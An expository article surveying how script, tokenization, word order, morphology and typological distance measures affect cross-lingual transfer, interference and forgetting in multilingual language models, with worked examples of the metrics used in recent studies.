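# How word order, script, morphology and syntax affect transfer and forgetting between languages in language models

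## Languages, scripts and multilingual models: the background

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers can train one on a single language, but they train most large models on text in dozens. The languages in such a model share its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so training on German, for example, can improve or worsen the model's English. Languages differ in script, word order, vocabulary and how they build words, and researchers have spent several years trying to find out which of these differences determine whether one language helps or harms another.

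Transfer between languages matters in practice because the supply of training text is uneven. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models in 30 languages and found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much training text. English makes up about 41% of the archive and Fijian about 0.0001%. For a language with as little text as Fijian, much depends on what a model can transfer from other languages.

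### How a language model learns from text

Training starts from random parameters. A program hides part of a text and has the network assign a probability to every possible filler. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the true filler more probable. Pretraining consists of billions of such steps on ordinary text without human labels. Many developers then fine-tune the model, training it more briefly on labelled examples of one task, such as sentences in which annotators have marked every person's name.

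Language models differ in what they are trained to predict. Masked models, such as Google's BERT (2018) and Facebook's multilingual XLM-R, learn to fill gaps at random positions using the words on both sides. Next-word models, which include OpenAI's GPT series and today's chatbots, learn to continue a text from the words before it. In *The dog chased the cat*, a masked model can use both *dog* and *cat* to predict *chased*, while a next-word model has only *The dog*. In a language that puts the verb last, the next-word model would see both nouns before predicting the verb. Word order therefore changes the prediction problem more directly for a next-word model than for a masked one, and a finding about one kind may not hold for the other. Most of the early evidence concerns masked models. Philippy, Guo and Haddadan (2023) reviewed it in *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors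 for Cross-Lingual Transfer* and described the same questions for GPT-like models as "relatively unexplored".

### Tokens, and why related languages share them

Both kinds of model work on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and the model keeps a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in a fixed vocabulary. The usual way to build that vocabulary is byte-pair encoding. It starts with bytes, the units in which computers store text, finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large sample, joins them into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces, so a tokenizer might cut the German *Trinkwasser* (drinking water) into *Trink* and *wasser*. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025)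 trained small models in nine languages with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma, which has about 250,000 tokens.

Where a tokenizer cuts words depends on the sample of text it learns from, and most samples are mostly in Latin letters. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) describe the result in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, a survey of why models do worse in some languages. Languages such as English get long, informative tokens, while many other scripts are broken into short fragments. UTF-8, the standard encoding, adds to the imbalance because it uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for an Arabic letter, and three for a Chinese or Devanagari character. The word *Hindi* takes 5 bytes in English, 8 in Urdu (ہندی) and 18 in Devanagari (हिन्दी). A training run with the same number of tokens for each language can therefore contain quite different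 amounts of content in each.

German and English share a script and many spellings, so one tokenizer gives them many tokens in common. Both have *warm* and *Winter*. The two languages use the same embedding for *warm*, so when German text changes it, the English word changes too. This sharing can help, but it can also mislead, since *die* is a German word for "the" and an English verb. Hindi and English share little beyond digits, punctuation and the occasional foreign word. Transfer does not require shared tokens, though. Philippy and colleagues found evidence of transfer between languages in different scripts, and concluded that token overlap alone cannot explain transfer.

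### Transfer, interference and forgetting

Transfer occurs when training in a source language improves a model's results in a target language. In a common test, researchers fine-tune a multilingual model on a task in English, such as finding people's names, and then run it on German sentences without giving it any labelled German examples. This is called zero-shot transfer. It works surprisingly well even in mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, which Google pretrained on separate texts in each language with no objective that linked sentences to their translations.

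Interference is a drop in performance in the target language caused by also training the model on the source language. Shani and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which adding related languages improved models of languages with little text but sometimes worsened models of languages with plenty. One suspected cause is limited capacity. As more languages share a model of fixed size, performance in each tends to fall, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality.

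Forgetting is the loss of an earlier language after training moves to a later one. For example, a model might learn English, then train only on Japanese, and afterwards do worse in English. Developers who adapt a finished model usually keep some of the old language in the training data, which can keep the loss small. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) reports results for an Nvidia model before and after training on a further 120 billion tokens, 55% of them English and 45% from Indian languages. On MILU, a set of exam-style questions in Indian languages and English, the score in Kannada rose from 32.8 to 47.2. English fell from 65.6 to 63.9, although it made up more than half of the new text, and Hindi fell from 53.1 to 51.4. These results illustrate how a gain in one language can come with small losses in others, though a drop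 of under two points in one run is weak evidence of forgetting.

### The ways in which languages differ

Of these differences between languages, researchers have studied word order most. Linguists classify languages by the order of subject (S), object (O) and verb (V) in a plain statement. English is SVO, as in *the dog chased the cat*. Japanese is SOV, as in *John ga tegami o yonda* ("John read the letter"), literally "John [subject] letter [object] read". Dryer's *Order of Subject, Object and Verb*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, lists 564 SOV and 488 SVO languages among 1,376. The other four orders total 135, and the remaining 189 languages, including German, have no dominant order. *Der Lehrer trinkt das Wasser* ("the teacher drinks the water") has the English order, but with an auxiliary the main verb goes to the end, as in *Der Lehrer hat das Wasser getrunken*,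 literally "the teacher has the water drunk".

Syntax covers much more than the position of the verb. English uses prepositions, which come before their noun phrase, as in *to the doctors*. Lezgian, a language of the Caucasus, uses postpositions, which come after it. Dryer's *Order of Adposition and Noun Phrase* gives the Lezgian example *duxturrin patariw*, literally "doctors to". Hindi and Japanese also have postpositions, and "in the house" in Hindi is *ghar mẽ*, literally "house in".

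Morphology is the internal structure of words. The textbook scale runs from isolating languages such as Chinese, which express grammar with separate words, through agglutinative ones such as Turkish, which string together easily separated endings, to fusional ones such as Latin, in which a single ending expresses several grammatical features. Boumaa Fijian marks the past in the isolating way, with a separate word, *aa*. Turkish adds an ending, as in *git-ti*, "went", which is "go" plus past. In Latin *amo*, "I love", the final *-o* marks person, number and tense. Spelling also matters for a language model. The Turkish past ending changes to match its stem (*git-ti*, *yap-tı*, *gel-di*), and a tokenizer has no rule for treating these variants as one marker.

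Labels such as "agglutinative" are rough. Bickel and Nichols warn in *Fusion of Selected Inflectional Formatives* that the scale behind them combines several properties that need not vary together. They measured one of these properties, how tightly grammatical markers attach to their word, and gave English and Turkish the same value. The border between morphology and syntax is also not firm. For example, Turkish expresses "in the house" with an ending (*evde*), while English uses a preposition. A study that finds an effect of "agglutinative morphology" may have found an effect of word length, the number of endings, or poor tokenization of those endings.

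Script is the easiest factor to define, and it affects the model's input most directly, through bytes and tokens. It is only loosely tied to the language. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, and a program can rewrite Hindi in Latin letters without changing its grammar.

### Why real languages do not separate these factors

The factors do not vary independently, so a researcher cannot isolate the effect of each by comparing languages. Four well-known languages illustrate the problem. The document counts come from FineWeb2, a large collection of web text from Common Crawl. Penedo and colleagues left English out because an earlier dataset already covered it. English makes up about 40% of the documents in Common Crawl.

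| Language | Script | Basic order | Morphology | Family | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | SVO, prepositions | few endings | Indo-European (Germanic) | about 40% of Common Crawl documents |
| German | Latin | SVO and SOV, mostly prepositions | fusional | Indo-European (Germanic) | 496 million documents |
| Hindi | Devanagari | SOV, postpositions | fusional | Indo-European (Indo-Aryan) | 22 million documents |
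| Japanese | Chinese characters and two syllabaries | SOV, postpositions | agglutinative | Japonic | 400 million documents |

Suppose that a model fine-tuned in English does well in German and badly in Hindi. Hindi uses a different script, puts the verb at the end, has postpositions instead of prepositions, is much more distantly related to English, and has less than a twentieth as much text available as German. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Testing Japanese would seem to rule out scarcity, since it has nearly as many documents as German, but Japanese differs from English in all the other ways.

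Adding languages to a study only partly separates the effects of different features, because the same combinations of features recur across the world. Dryer's *Relationship between the Order of Object and Verb* cross-tabulates the order of object and verb with the type of adposition (preposition or postposition). In his sample, 472 languages put the object before the verb and use postpositions, and 456 put the verb before the object and use prepositions. Only 14 combine object-verb order with prepositions, and 42 combine verb-object order with postpositions. A study comparing SOV with SVO languages therefore nearly always compares postpositions with prepositions too, and other grammatical features also correlate with the position of the verb.

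The bundling of language traits has already misled research on models. Philippy and colleagues discuss two studies that found transfer to be largely independent of token overlap. In both, language pairs with less overlap also tended to differ more in word order, so the two influences were hard to tell apart. Other experiments varied the overlap artificially and again found little effect, but their only pair with different word order was English and Hindi, which already share few tokens because their scripts differ.

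The amount of text in a language depends on how it is measured. FineWeb2 has more documents in German than in Japanese, but more words in Japanese (331 billion) than in German (262 billion). Japanese does not put spaces between words, so its word count depends on the program that divides them. The kind of text also varies between languages. For 1,320 of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in the collection, more than half of the documents come from Bible sites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects. Several of the experiments that Philippy and colleagues reviewed found that transfer weakens when the source and target texts come from different domains, so a model may do badly in a small language partly because of what the texts in that language are about.

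Hindi and Urdu come closest to a natural experiment on the effect of script. In everyday speech they are nearly one language, with the same basic grammar, but Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu a form of the Arabic script. Comparing them holds word order and morphology almost constant while the script changes. Vocabulary and the amount of available text also differ. Formal Hindi draws its scholarly vocabulary from Sanskrit and formal Urdu from Persian and Arabic, and FineWeb2 has 11.2 billion words of Hindi and 2.7 billion of Urdu.

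Factors other than script can complicate comparisons between Hindi and Urdu. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) fine-tuned one model to score English-to-Hindi translations and another to score English-to-Urdu translations, then measured how well their scores agreed with human ratings, using Kendall's tau (where 1 is perfect agreement). On Urdu, the Hindi-trained model did almost as well as the Urdu-trained one, 0.39 against 0.40. On Hindi, the Urdu-trained model did much worse than the Hindi-trained one, 0.48 against 0.58. Script alone probably doesn't explain this asymmetry, since the difference between the scripts is the same in both directions. The paper suggests that vocabulary or the quality of the ratings may be responsible, but does not settle the question.

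Whether word order matters for transfer is too broad a question to answer without specifying the task and the training regime. In one study that Philippy and colleagues reviewed, the similarity of two languages was highly important for labelling parts of speech, moderately important for answering questions about a passage, and of low importance for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The training regime matters because a model that learns from two languages mixed together from the start is in a different position from one that finishes training on English before it sees any Hindi. Evidence can settle the narrower question of which factor changes the result for a given task and training regime.

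## How transfer, interference and forgetting are measured

Researchers measure transfer, interference and forgetting with several metrics, which differ in their baseline, in what zero means and in sign. Two studies can therefore report opposite signs for the same pair of languages even if they agree on the facts.

### Scores on a task

The simplest measure of transfer is the zero-shot score, which researchers report as accuracy or F1. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct items the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. If a name-finding model fine-tuned in English reaches an F1 of 0.70 in German and 0.40 in Hindi, the gap does not show that English transfers better to German than to Hindi, because the model may have learned less Hindi in pretraining or the Hindi test may be harder.

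Holding the target language fixed and changing the source removes this problem. Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, did so on ten tasks. Their measure, performance loss, is the cost of choosing one source over the best available one, where p is the score in the target language:

performance loss = 100 × (p_best − p_chosen) / p_best

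The loss from choosing a source language is the gap between its score and the best source's score, as a percentage of the best score. If the best source gives an F1 of 0.50 in Hindi and English gives 0.40, choosing English gives a loss of 20%. The loss is never negative, and it is zero when the chosen source is the best one. Because the gap is divided by the best score, the same gap gives a larger loss in a language where all scores are low. The loss does not measure how good the best source is, so it is still zero if every source gives an F1 of 0.10.

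### Loss in bilingual models

Pretraining experiments can do without a labelled task by using the model's loss on a test text. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the true token, and lower is better. It depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so a loss in Hindi is not directly comparable with one in German. Losses are comparable between two models that use the same tokenizer and are tested on the same target text, and the two largest sets of bilingual experiments rely on such comparisons.

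*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) compares models by how much text they need to reach the same loss. One model trains on d = 42 billion tokens of the target language. Another model of the same size trains on a half-and-half mixture of source and target text until it matches the first model's loss, and σ_bi is the total number of tokens it needs.

bilingual transfer score = −(σ_bi − 2d) / d

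Without any transfer, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, since only half of its text is in the target language, and the score is 0. If it needs only 75.6 billion, the score is −(75.6 − 84)/42 = +0.2. Positive scores mean transfer and negative scores mean interference. A score of 0.2 means that the bilingual model needs 10% less target-language text, not 20% less, because it trains on 37.8 billion tokens of the target language and the monolingual model trains on 42 billion.

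Each score applies only to the model size and token budget used to measure it. Longpre and colleagues found that the score rises with model size, so two languages that interfere in a small model may have little effect on each other in a larger one. The score is undefined if the bilingual model never reaches the monolingual model's loss.

Most of the scores in the ATLAS matrix are also estimates. It covers 38 × 38 = 1,444 combinations, of which the team measured 80 directly. For the others they took a model pretrained on about 420 languages, continued its training on one language at a time, and recorded what happened to the loss in all the rest. They summarize each run with a finetuning adaptation score:

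finetuning adaptation score = average over the further training of (loss before − loss during)

If the loss on Portuguese is 2.00 before the model trains on Spanish and averages 1.90 while it does, the score is +0.10, and a positive score again means the training helped. A statistical model predicted bilingual transfer scores from features of these loss curves, with an R² of 0.85 in cross-validation (1 is perfect prediction). However, the method estimates the effect of joint training from sequential training runs, where forgetting also raises the loss. The directly measured pairs come from ten languages with moderate or large amounts of text, so the estimates for languages such as Urdu and Pashto are extrapolations.

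Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, compare losses directly. L_A is the loss on language A of a model trained only on A, and L_AB the loss on A of a model trained on A and B:

interference score = (L_A − L_AB) / L_A

If adding B raises the loss on A from 2.0 to 2.2, the score is (2.0 − 2.2)/2.0 = −0.1. Despite the name, a lower score means more interference. In the matrix of scores, each row is the language affected and each column is the language added, so a row average shows how well a language resists interference from others, and a column average shows how much it interferes with them.

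A score of zero means something different here than in ATLAS. Alastruey and colleagues trained every model for 10,000 steps, whether on one language or two. If the batches were the same size, the bilingual model trained on only about half as much text in language A, and some of the rise in loss comes from that shortage rather than from language B. To get an interference score of 0, the bilingual model would then have to match the monolingual one with half the text in A. In ATLAS, the same result would get a transfer score of −(42 − 84)/42 = +1. A pair of languages could therefore easily have a negative interference score and a positive transfer score. All but one of the scores in the interference matrix are negative, but this is weaker evidence against transfer than it first appears.

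### A matrix of scores for languages learned in sequence

When a model learns languages one after another, researchers test it on every language after each stage. The results form a matrix R, in which R(i, j) is the score on language j after training on language i. Here is an invented example with three languages.

| After training on | English score | German score | Japanese score |
|---|---|---|---|
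| English | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| then German | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| then Japanese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Forward transfer uses the cells above the diagonal, which are zero-shot scores on languages the model has not yet been trained on. Each stage except the last has a mean score over all later languages, and forward transfer is the average of these means. After English, the mean for German and Japanese is 0.50. After German, the score for Japanese is 0.42. Forward transfer is (0.50 + 0.42) / 2 = 0.46.

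Backward transfer compares the final score in each earlier language with the score just after the model learned it. With T languages:

backward transfer = average over i = 1 … T − 1 of [R(T, i) − R(i, i)]

English fell by 0.18 and German by 0.12, an average change of −0.15. A negative average indicates forgetting, and a positive one means that training on later languages improved scores on earlier ones.

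In *What Causes Knowledge Loss in Multilingual Language Models?*, Khelli, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 52 languages in turn to mark items such as times and places in short requests. They measured a backward transfer of −0.08 and a forward transfer of 0.55. Their printed formula for backward transfer uses row T − 1 instead of the final row, which omits the effect of the last language. In the example above, it would give −0.03 instead of −0.15. This may be a misprint, and it should matter much less with 52 languages.

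Forward transfer, as defined here, is a raw score with no baseline, so a score of 0.55 does not show how much the earlier languages contributed. Backward transfer is a difference between scores, but it depends on the order of the languages. It also measures only behaviour, so a loss does not necessarily mean that the model has lost its internal representation of the language.

Khelli and colleagues also compare average scores several stages apart, with each average taken over all the languages learned so far. Adding a hard language can lower this average and look like forgetting even when the model has forgotten nothing. For example, if a model scores 0.80 in both English and German and then learns Japanese, reaching 0.71, the average falls to 0.77 even if the English and German scores stay the same. The paper's formula for "performance shift" subtracts the later score from the earlier one,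 so a positive number means a decline.

### Pairs of sentences, and gains that cancel

Studies of grammar often use pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as *The cats sleep* and *The cats sleeps*. The model gets a pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the acceptable sentence, so guessing gives 50%. Studies usually measure transfer as the difference in accuracy between two models. For example, *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) describes models trained on a first language and then on English. Some models saw first-language text containing evidence that grammatical rules depend on how phrases nest inside one another, while the controls saw text without it. The evidence raised accuracy on one English test by 1.69 points when the first language was German and by 1.04 when it was Russian.

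A difference in accuracy is a net figure. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, split it into its two parts. They trained bilingual models with English as the L2 and 15 different L1s, and for each pair of languages a monolingual English model with the same tokenizer. They then tested both kinds on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 English sentence pairs:

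positive transfer = (pairs only the bilingual model gets right) / (all pairs)

negative transfer = (pairs only the monolingual model gets right) / (all pairs)

Suppose a monolingual and a bilingual model each get 800 of 1,000 pairs right, but each solves 60 that the other misses. Their accuracy is the same, but positive transfer (the share of pairs only the bilingual model solves) and negative transfer (the share only the monolingual model solves) are both 0.06. Positive minus negative transfer always equals the change in accuracy, so reporting both rates gives the accuracy difference and also shows gains and losses that cancel out.

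This measure also picks up noise. Two monolingual models that start from different random parameters would disagree on some pairs too, and comparing them would show how much of each rate is unrelated to the L1. The measure also depends on how much English each model has trained on. The monolingual model trains on English for all 64,000 steps, while a bilingual model that starts on English at step 48,000 has 16,000 steps of mixed text. If half of that text is English, the bilingual model gets about an eighth as much English as the monolingual one. Some of the "negative transfer" in late starters must come from this shortage, and Issam and colleagues describe lower proficiency in English as part of the effect.

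### Structural priming

Psychologists use structural priming to test whether two languages share grammatical representations. People who have just heard a sentence with a certain structure are more likely to use that structure next, even in their other language. Dutch, like English, has two ways to describe giving: *De leraar geeft een boek aan het meisje* ("the teacher gives a book to the girl") and *De leraar geeft het meisje een boek* ("the teacher gives the girl a book"). To test a language model, a researcher puts one of these sentences before an English target such as *The chef throws a ball to the boy* and compares the probability the model gives the target with the probability it gives *The chef throws the boy a ball*.

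priming effect = share of probability for the *to* version after a Dutch sentence of the same type − its share after a Dutch sentence of the other type

If the *to* version receives 0.60 of the combined probability of the two English sentences after the matching Dutch sentence and 0.50 after the other Dutch sentence, the effect is +0.10. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) used this measure to repeat, with language models, an experiment on 32 Dutch–English bilinguals. Nearly all the models showed the same pattern as the people. In one, the effect was only marginally significant.

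Other studies use surprisal, which is −log p. *Beetle* (2026), a set of bilingual models, compares the surprisal of targets after matching and non-matching primes. With natural logs, if the surprisal is 20.0 after a match and 20.5 after a mismatch, the target is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as probable after the match. The sign of the difference depends on the order of subtraction.

Priming has an advantage over simple comparisons of scores. The researcher changes the Dutch sentence and keeps the model and the English sentences the same, so any change in probability must come from the prime. As *Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models* (2023) notes, the test also needs no access to the model's internal states. It is less certain what the test shows about grammar, because the *to* version mentions the object before the recipient in both languages,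 and a model that tracks only this order could produce the same effect. The method also works only with alternative structures that exist in both languages, which leaves out many of the differences that might cause interference.

Issam and colleagues tried to get around this restriction by putting an L1 translation of the acceptable sentence before each English pair and measuring whether it pushed the model towards the acceptable or the unacceptable version. This design can reveal harm from an L1 structure that English does not allow. The team repeated the test with a second translation system, and the results correlated at 0.92 or higher for every L1, so bad translations are unlikely to explain the effect. However, a translation also carries the sentence's meaning and vocabulary, so the effect is not purely structural.

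### From grammars to a distance

To test whether similar languages transfer better, researchers also need a numerical measure of similarity, which most take from databases compiled by linguists. These include the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), the source of Dryer's counts, and Grambank, which covers syntax and morphology in about 2,500 languages. URIEL (Littell et al., 2017) combines WALS and other sources into a list of ones and zeros for each language. A program called lang2vec retrieves these lists.

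| Language | SVO | SOV | Prepositions | Postpositions | Adjective before noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hindi | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Japanese | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Cosine distance treats the lists as vectors u and v:

cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The product u · v counts the features for which both languages have a 1, and ‖u‖ is the square root of the number of ones in u. English and Hindi have three ones each and share one of them, so their distance is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. The distance between Hindi and Japanese is 0.

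The distances researchers download from URIEL are not always cosine distances. Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, tried to recompute them and found that the documentation describes two formulas. One is the cosine distance, and the other uses the angle between the vectors, (2/π) × arccos(cosine similarity), which would put English and Hindi at 0.78 in the example. The angular formula reproduced 93% of the stored syntactic distances and the cosine formula 24%.

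Missing data are a more serious problem. Toossi and colleagues inferred that URIEL replaces a missing value with 0, which is also the code for a feature that the language lacks. If the entry for Hindi adjectives were missing from the table, the cosine distance between English and Hindi would rise from 0.67 to 1. When every value is missing, URIEL appears to fill the list with ones, so two languages with no data come out as identical. Of its 4,005 languages, 43% have no syntactic data and 31% have no data on syntax or sounds. Most of these languages have few speakers and little text, and predictions of transfer would be most useful for them.

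URIEL also offers lists in which it has filled the gaps using the languages closest to a given language in ancestry, location and known features. The filled values are sensible guesses about grammar, but they make a "syntactic" distance partly a measure of family and geography. A correlation between that distance and transfer might reflect shared ancestry, with its shared vocabulary, more than shared syntax. Issam and colleagues used these filled lists. The six L1s closest to English by their measure are all Indo-European, whereas only one of the other nine is. The eight closest also include six of the eight languages in Latin script. Better data would not remove this overlap between syntactic distance, family and script, because it exists in the languages themselves.

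### Repairs to the distances

*URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) added Grambank and other databases, raising the number of languages with syntactic data from 2,269 to 3,730 and including morphology for the first time. It replaced the stored distances with a function that calculates them on request and does not compare languages with no data in common. The old database put Croatian and Serbian, which are nearly the same language, at a distance of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, while URIEL+ puts them at 0.00. Any study that used the old figure for such a pair had a large error in its main variable.

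Even after the additions, 87% of the values are missing. Khan and colleagues tested ways of filling them by hiding a fifth of the known values and predicting them. Filling from neighbours was right 87% of the time and the best method 89%, against 80% for simply using the average. Those are respectable figures, but the hidden values came from cells that linguists had already filled. The real gaps are concentrated in languages that few linguists have described, where there is less to predict from. URIEL+ therefore attaches confidence scores to its distances, one of which is completeness:

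completeness = 1 − (share missing in language 1 + share missing in language 2) / 2

If 40% of the data is missing for one language and 80% for the other, completeness is 0.40. URIEL+ contains no information on scripts, so a study that uses only its distances cannot separate the effects of script from those of grammar.

Adding data does not stop the formula from counting correlated features more than once, because it gives each feature equal weight. In Dryer's counts, SOV languages nearly always have postpositions, so a distance that treats verb order and adpositions as independent counts one difference twice. *Modality Matching Matters* (Ng, Khan and colleagues, 2025) groups correlated features into "islands" and compares languages island by island. For ancestry, it uses a geometry suited to tree shapes, because the old lists gave German's link to English the same weight as its far older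 link to Hindi. For geography, it represents a language by the distribution of its speakers instead of a single point on the map. It also averages the three distances into one.

Each distance was tested by using it to choose source languages. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the island-based distance cut performance loss from 6.2 to 3.8, and for machine translation the new ancestry measure cut it from 12.5 to 8.0. But on a topic-classification test covering 799 target languages, the ancestry measure increased the loss, and the average of all three distances raised it from 38.1 to 46.7. The average did better than the old distances on seven of nine datasets.

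### One symmetric number for an asymmetric effect

A single distance ranks languages the same way for every task, and the 2026 comparison of ten tasks shows that this can work very badly. With the model XLM-R, the performance loss on question answering was 8.3 when the source language was chosen by grammatical distance and 21.3 when it was chosen by family distance. For finding names in African languages, family distance did better, with a loss of 14.0 compared with 22.7 for grammatical distance. The question-answering test had only nine languages, so its exact figures deserve little weight. On one topic-classification test with 185 target languages, always choosing English gave a loss of 13.0, while each of the six distances gave a loss of at least 23.9. Rankers trained on transfer results from the same task often did much better than any single distance, which suggests that the distances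 contain useful information but that the right way to weight them depends on the task.

Distances between languages are also the same in both directions, because swapping u and v in the cosine formula doesn't change the result. Transfer and interference often differ by direction. Across the ATLAS matrix, the benefit of language A to B had a correlation of −0.11 with the benefit of B to A, although benefits between related languages in the same script were close to symmetric. Alastruey and colleagues also found asymmetric interference, and similarity between sentence embeddings, another symmetric measure, did not predict it.

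The correlation of −0.11 between the two directions roughly limits how much of the variation in these scores any symmetric distance could explain. The best symmetric prediction for a pair of languages is the average of its two scores, and these averages account for a fraction (1 + r)/2 of the total variance, where r is the correlation. With r = −0.11, this is about 45%. A symmetric distance would therefore leave more than half of the variation unexplained, even if it came from a grammar database with no missing values and the right weight for each feature. The limit is approximate because most of the scores are estimates.

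One remedy is to add a term for each source language and each target language to the statistical model. These terms account for languages that help or harm nearly every partner, perhaps because their text is plentiful, varied or badly tokenized. The distance between two languages is then used to explain only the variation specific to that pair.

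## Comparing language pairs in finished models

Researchers can study transfer without pretraining a model by running zero-shot tests on an existing multilingual model. They test many language pairs and check whether the scores correlate with some measure of linguistic distance. Each test takes little compute, so these studies cover many languages, but they are observational, and researchers cannot alter the languages they compare.

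### Early results from part-of-speech tagging

Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, fine-tuned mBERT to label each word's part of speech. A model fine-tuned only on Urdu labelled Hindi with 91.1% accuracy despite the difference in script, compared with 97.1% for a model fine-tuned on Hindi. English transferred well to Bulgarian (87.1%), which uses Cyrillic, but badly to Japanese (49.4%). Pires and colleagues suspected that word order was the reason, since English and Bulgarian are SVO and Japanese is SOV. They averaged the accuracies over groups of languages, excluding tests in the fine-tuning language.

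| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy on SVO languages | Accuracy on SOV languages |
|---|---|---|
| SVO languages | 81.6% | 66.5% |
| SOV languages | 64.0% | 64.2% |

They concluded that transfer works best between languages with the same word order, but only the SVO column supports this. SOV languages did slightly better with SVO sources than with SOV ones. The make-up of the groups may explain why the columns differ. Of the 24 SVO languages, 21 are European and 20 use the Latin alphabet, while the ten SOV languages come from six families and use seven scripts. The 81.6% may therefore be due as much to shared ancestry and script as to word order.

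The model did need pretraining on the target language in the script used in the test. On sentences that mix Hindi and English, mBERT scored 86.6% when the Hindi words were in Devanagari and 50.4% when they were in Latin letters, a form of Hindi missing from its pretraining data.

*From Zero to Hero* (Lauscher et al., 2020) extended the question to five tasks. According to *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (Idris, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026), it found that similarity between languages predicted transfer in tagging, parsing and named-entity recognition, and that the size of the pretraining corpus also mattered. Philippy and colleagues add that word order seemed to matter more for mBERT than for XLM-R, perhaps because mBERT encodes more syntax. The 2020 study used only one source language, so its results could not show whether poor transfer came from a target language's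 distance from the source or from the target's own difficulty.

de Vries, Wieling and Nissim (2022), in *Make the Best of Cross-lingual Transfer*, removed that restriction for part-of-speech tagging. They fine-tuned XLM-R on each of 65 languages and tested every version on 105. Average accuracy was 94.1% within a language and 57.4% across languages. They then used regression to estimate how much each factor contributed, holding the others constant. Having the target language in XLM-R's pretraining was worth 19.2 points, and the largest distance between basic vocabularies cost 12.7 points compared with the smallest. A shared family added 6.8 points. A shared script added 5.0, of which 3.6 came from sharing a type of script, such as an alphabet, and 1.4 from sharing the script itself. The same order of subject, object and verb added only 1.3.

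That 1.3 is far below the 17.6-point gap between the two kinds of source in the SVO column above, although the studies used different models and languages. Most of the earlier gap may have come from family, script and vocabulary. Alternatively, the regression may have assigned some of the effect of word order to family and vocabulary, because related languages usually share all three. The regression results do not show which explanation is right. De Vries and colleagues had the same problem with script. Languages written in Chinese characters, Japanese kana, Korean Hangul or Thai script did poorly with sources in other scripts, but each of these scripts belongs to only one family or language in their data, so they did not conclude that script was the cause.

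### The best predictor changes with the task

In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025) compared three tasks across 263 languages from 33 families. Two of the tasks were grammatical: part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing, which identifies which word depends on which (in *the dog chased the cat*, *dog* is the subject of *chased*). For these, they tested existing taggers and parsers for 70 languages on 153 languages. These tools rely partly on mBERT. The third task was to classify sentences into seven topics, using translations of the same sentences in 194 languages.

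They built three kinds of topic classifier. One counted sequences of one to four characters, another did the same after romanizing the text, and the third used mBERT's sentence representations. The character-based classifiers had no pretraining, so the team knew exactly what text each had learned from.

Blaschke and colleagues tested ten possible predictors. Two measured grammar (the syntactic features in lang2vec, and Grambank) and two measured sounds. The others were ancestry, geography, basic vocabulary, shared characters, shared words or character sequences, and the size of the training set. When a grammar database had no value for a feature, they skipped the feature instead of counting it as absent. They correlated each measure with the scores separately for each target language, then averaged the correlations across target languages.

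| Task and input | Strongest predictor | Average correlation | Points lost by choosing the source with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Syntactic similarity | 0.57 | 7 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Syntactic similarity | 0.37 | 10 |
| Topics, original characters | Shared three-character sequences | 0.65 | 4 |
| Topics, romanized | Similar basic vocabulary | 0.61 | 7 |
| Topics, mBERT representations | Shared characters | 0.27 | 12 |

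The last column gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the best source and the source the measure ranks first. It is not the relative loss that Ng and colleagues use.

The three topic classifiers were trained on the same labeled sentences, so differences in what predicted their results come from the form of the input. Character overlap correlated at 0.49 with the first classifier's results, but at only 0.11 after romanization put every language in the same alphabet. With mBERT, no similarity measure predicted much, and pretraining mattered more. Average accuracy was 68.3% when mBERT's pretraining had covered both languages, 46.5% when it had covered only the target, 36.1% for only the source, and 33.2% for neither.

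Much of this pattern comes from what each task requires. A parser has to recover relations that languages mark through word order, endings and function words, so it learns useful cues from a source language with similar grammar. A topic classifier that counts short character sequences can recognize *football* in another language if the spelling is similar, but it uses very little information about word order. The best source languages for one task may therefore be poor ones for another. Blaschke and colleagues found that choosing a parser's source language by its tagging results lowered parsing scores by 1 point on average, while choosing by topic classification results lowered them by 10 to 18 points.

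Ng and colleagues measured this dependence across ten tasks as the share of variation in loss that lay between tasks. With XLM-R, the share was 0.54 when the source language was chosen by family distance and 0.10 when it was chosen by an equal average of six distances. Averaging makes the choice more dependable on an unfamiliar task, but it hides which of the six distances were informative.

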